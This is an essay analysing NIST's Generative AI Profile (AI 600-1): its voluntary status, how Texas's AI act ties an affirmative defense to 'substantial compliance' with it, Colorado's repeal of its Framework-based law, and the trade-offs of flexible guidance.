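The Profile is a companion to the Framework, which NIST describes in the Profile's first paragraph as "intended for voluntary use". NIST is not a regulator, so it can't order a company to follow either document, and it doesn't certify anyone. If a supplier advertises that its chatbot "complies with NIST AI 600-1", that is the judgment of the supplier, or perhaps of a consultant it hired.

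Every table lists its actions under the column heading "Suggested Action". The actions begin with verbs such as "Establish" and "Devise", so they can look like orders when someone quotes them without that heading.

Skipping a suggested action doesn't remove a duty that comes from another source. In GV-1.4-001, for example, NIST suggests policies to prevent a system from generating content such as child sexual abuse material. A company may ignore that suggestion, but the criminal law on such material still applies to it.

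### Non-prescriptive

NIST explains this approach most clearly in its *Playbook FAQ* from 2022, when the Framework was still a draft: "To remain non-prescriptive, suggestions are specific but not too granular." NIST doesn't expect users to review or carry out all of the Playbook's suggestions.

The Profile's actions work in much the same way. One of them, GV-1.3-007, is to devise a plan for halting the development or use of a generative AI system that poses "unacceptable negative risk". NIST leaves open which risks are unacceptable, who decides, how quickly the system has to stop, and what must change before it can restart.

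The action just before GV-1.3-007, GV-1.3-006, helps a little by giving examples of unacceptable risk much like those in the Framework, but one of them, that "large-scale risks could occur", could describe almost any widely used model. In the Framework, NIST advises organizations to stop in similar situations, whereas in GV-1.3-007 it suggests only having a plan to stop, so someone who reads only the Profile will miss the stronger advice.

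Two companies that sell chatbots could both truthfully say that they have carried out GV-1.3-007, the action of planning how to halt a system, even if their plans differ greatly. Suppose the first plans to withdraw its chatbot within an hour if testers find that it gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent. The head of safety can do this without asking anyone, and the staff rehearse it twice a year. At the second company, the board will discuss a withdrawal at its next quarterly meeting if there has been a serious incident. A customer would learn more by asking what triggers a company's plan and whether anyone has tried it than by asking whether the company has one.

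### How others can give the text legal force

Others can make the Profile binding even though NIST can't. For example, a hospital could write parts of it into a contract, and a supplier that ignored them would be in breach. A company that advertises that it follows the Profile also takes on some legal risk, since a false claim can be deceptive even if following the Profile is voluntary.

Legislators can go further and refer to the text in a statute. Texas did this with the Profile and Colorado with the Framework, though Colorado has since reversed that decision. Such a statute doesn't make NIST's text more precise, so if legislators don't define what it means to follow the text, the courts will have to.

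### The Texas defense

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect at the start of 2026. It covers all kinds of AI systems and mostly bans intentional wrongdoing, such as deploying a system meant to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. A few of its duties don't depend on intent, such as the requirement that health care providers tell patients about AI used in their treatment.

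The state's attorney general enforces the act, and private citizens can't sue under it. Before suing, the attorney general must give the company written notice and wait 60 days. The company avoids the suit if it corrects the violation in that time, documents the correction and changes its policies where necessary. Otherwise, it faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it considers uncurable. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day.

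The Profile comes up in one of the defenses. A defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through any of the following:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes that a violation has occurred;
- testing, including red-teaming;
- following guidelines set by state agencies;
- an internal review process, if the defendant "substantially complies" with the most recent version of the Profile or with another nationally or internationally recognized framework for managing AI risk.

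Following the Profile is therefore not a defense in itself. The defendant must also have found the violation, and following the Profile matters only if the defendant found it through internal review.

A clinic might redesign its forms and accidentally drop the notice about AI. If its own annual review catches the mistake, the clinic's defense requires showing that it substantially complies with the Profile or a similar framework. If a patient complains first, the clinic can rely on that feedback instead, whether or not it follows the Profile. If the clinic learns of the mistake only from the attorney general's letter, it probably has no such defense, but it still has 60 days to fix it.

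Several legal commentators describe the provision differently. The law firm Jackson Walker's summary, *Texas 89th Legislature*, presents substantial compliance with the Profile as enough by itself. Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) is closer to the statute, since it limits the defense to companies that discover violations, but it leaves out the internal review. Driscoll (2026) writes in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* that companies that substantially comply receive a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning a court assumes they were careful until someone proves otherwise. The act contains such a presumption, but it is in a separate provision and doesn't depend on following any framework. A company that relied on one of these summaries could easily overestimate its legal protection.

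The defense also fits poorly with the rest of the act. Most of the bans depend on intent, and a company can hardly discover its own intent through internal review, although it could discover that one of its teams had deliberately built something unlawful. The defense also doesn't require the company to fix what it finds, so on a literal reading, a company could find a violation, leave it in place and escape liability. A court would probably resist that reading, because the act is to be construed broadly to serve its purposes, which include protecting people from foreseeable risks.

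### What a Texas court would have to decide

Neither the act's general definitions nor those in the chapter containing the defense explain "substantially complies". The phrase is hard to apply to a list of 212 suggestions, many of which won't concern a given defendant. Counting the actions a company has adopted would be a poor test, because a clinic that skipped everything meant for model developers would score badly without having done anything wrong.

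A better test would be whether the company considered the actions relevant to its system, adopted those that addressed real risks, and had good reasons for omitting the rest. But it isn't clear that a court would examine all this. The company whose board meets quarterly has nominally carried out GV-1.3-007, and a judge might be reluctant to hold it to a standard that NIST never set.

Whatever the test, a company will need records. Driscoll points out that the act doesn't require companies to keep them but lets the attorney general demand information about a system's purpose, training data, performance, known limitations and safeguards. He advises companies to organize their documentation around those topics. The Profile can help. In GV-1.6-003, for example, NIST suggests an inventory of generative AI systems that records where the data came from, known issues and who is responsible for human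 oversight.

"Most recent version" is simpler for now, since NIST has published only one final version of the Profile. If NIST publishes another, the new version will become the benchmark in Texas without a vote by the legislature. The defense has no grace period for companies that followed the old version, and it doesn't specify whether the relevant version is the one current at the time of the violation, its discovery or the trial. Even a change of title could cause a dispute, because the act quotes the current title in full, including "Artificial Intelligence", a term that federal agencies are now replacing.

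The act's reference to other recognized frameworks should prevent the worst of these problems. It also matters for systems that the Profile doesn't cover. For example, a company whose software scores job applicants without generating any content could hardly comply with a document about generative AI. The company would do better to rely on the Framework, which the act doesn't name but which very likely counts as nationally recognized.

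### Texas enforcement so far

By 5 June 2026, according to Driscoll, nobody had been sued under the act, so no court had interpreted the defense. The attorney general has continued to use older laws against technology companies. On 23 October 2026 Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they market ChatGPT as safe although its safeguards fail to protect users. The state sued under its deceptive trade practices laws and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (Smalley 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). In the past year the attorney general has also sued or settled with Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox under consumer protection law (Klibanoff 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*).

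The defense that mentions the Profile applies only to actions brought under the Texas AI act, so it doesn't protect a company against a claim of deceptive trade practices. Driscoll adds that such a claim is easier to prove because it doesn't depend on the act's standard of intent. For many companies, the Profile is therefore probably less useful as a legal defense than the act at first suggests. Its advice on testing may help more by keeping a company from making statements about its product that turn out to be false.

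The state also wants the court to require OpenAI to get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for new models. The Profile has no comparable requirement. In GV-3.2-001, NIST suggests policies for independent evaluation in proportion to the risks, but leaves the organization to choose the evaluator and decide what to do with the results.

### Colorado's change of course

Colorado gave the Framework a larger role than Texas gives the Profile. Its 2024 AI law required organizations to use reasonable care when AI contributed to important decisions about people. They could demonstrate that care by maintaining a risk management program consistent with the Framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The Framework could also help a company establish an affirmative defense, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. Legislators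 didn't refer to the Profile, which NIST had not yet published.

On 14 May 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*. The law does not mention NIST or any risk management framework. It applies to automated technology that materially influences decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, insurance and housing. Organizations must tell people in advance that they use such technology. If a decision goes against someone, the organization has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. It must also keep records for at least three years and, as far as is commercially reasonable, offer human review.

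These duties are much more prescriptive than anything in the Framework or the Profile. A company can check whether it sent a letter within 30 days, but it can't check in the same way whether its program is "consistent" with a document that leaves most decisions to the reader.

Colorado's new law exempts general-purpose chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for important decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits using their output for such decisions. In GV-3.2-003, NIST also suggests an acceptable use policy, with criteria for the queries a system should refuse. A company could follow that voluntary suggestion and still not qualify for the exemption because its policy lacked the prohibition Colorado requires.

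The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but that date was not certain when the governor signed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it. x.AI had challenged the 2024 law as unconstitutional, and the federal government joined the case, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Even this more specific law leaves some important details to the state's attorney general, who must issue rules by 1 January on the explanations that follow an adverse decision and on people's rights to correct their data and ask for a human review. The attorney general may also clarify what "materially influence" a decision means, but has no deadline.

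### The dispute over flexibility

In the Framework's executive summary, NIST says it wants the Framework to be flexible enough to suit organizations of all sizes and in all sectors, to adapt as AI develops, and to be put into practice to varying degrees.

The Profile contains another argument, which I find stronger. 

NIST AI 600-1 refers to the "generally immature state of the science of AI measurement and safety". If nobody can yet measure a risk well, a fixed threshold is partly a guess, and companies might aim for the number and stop thinking about the risk. A threshold set in 2024 would also have been based on much weaker models.

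Critics of the 2024 Colorado law were concerned that its standards were vague. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes the new law as simplifying compliance by removing "vague standards and AI-governance requirements". Flexible text works well as advice, but it is harder to work with when a company may have to prove in court that it followed it. NIST never wrote the Framework as a legal test, so the problem lies more with legislators who borrow the text without adding a test of their own.

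Flexibility also makes it easy to claim alignment. The two chatbot companies could publish the same sentence about following the Profile, and a customer couldn't tell them apart. Laws against deception only partly solve this, because they work better on specific claims than on vague ones, which are hard to prove false. In a 2024 settlement with Texas, which Driscoll describes, the health care AI company Pieces Technologies had to disclose its accuracy metrics and the method behind them. Publishing an error rate along with how it was measured lets others check the claim.

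A legal test of substantial compliance makes it even harder for small firms to tailor the Profile. A firm that isn't sure how much is enough may adopt more than it needs or pay a lawyer to decide. In Texas, a small firm might do better to test its system and take complaints seriously, since a firm that discovers a violation in either way is protected even if it follows no framework.

NIST could reduce some of these problems without setting thresholds for everyone. GV-1.3-007 could suggest that the plan name a trigger, give a particular person the authority to act, and include regular rehearsals. Each organization would still choose its own trigger, but it would be clear that the plan of the company whose board meets quarterly is weak. These additions would make the document longer and create more work for organizations whose systems pose little risk.

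The same flexibility makes it difficult to find out whether the Profile works. Organizations that say they use it may have done very different things, so a comparison of their incident rates with those of non-users would be hard to interpret. Studying particular practices would be more informative. For example, researchers could test whether companies that rehearse a shutdown withdraw faulty systems sooner than companies that only have a written plan.
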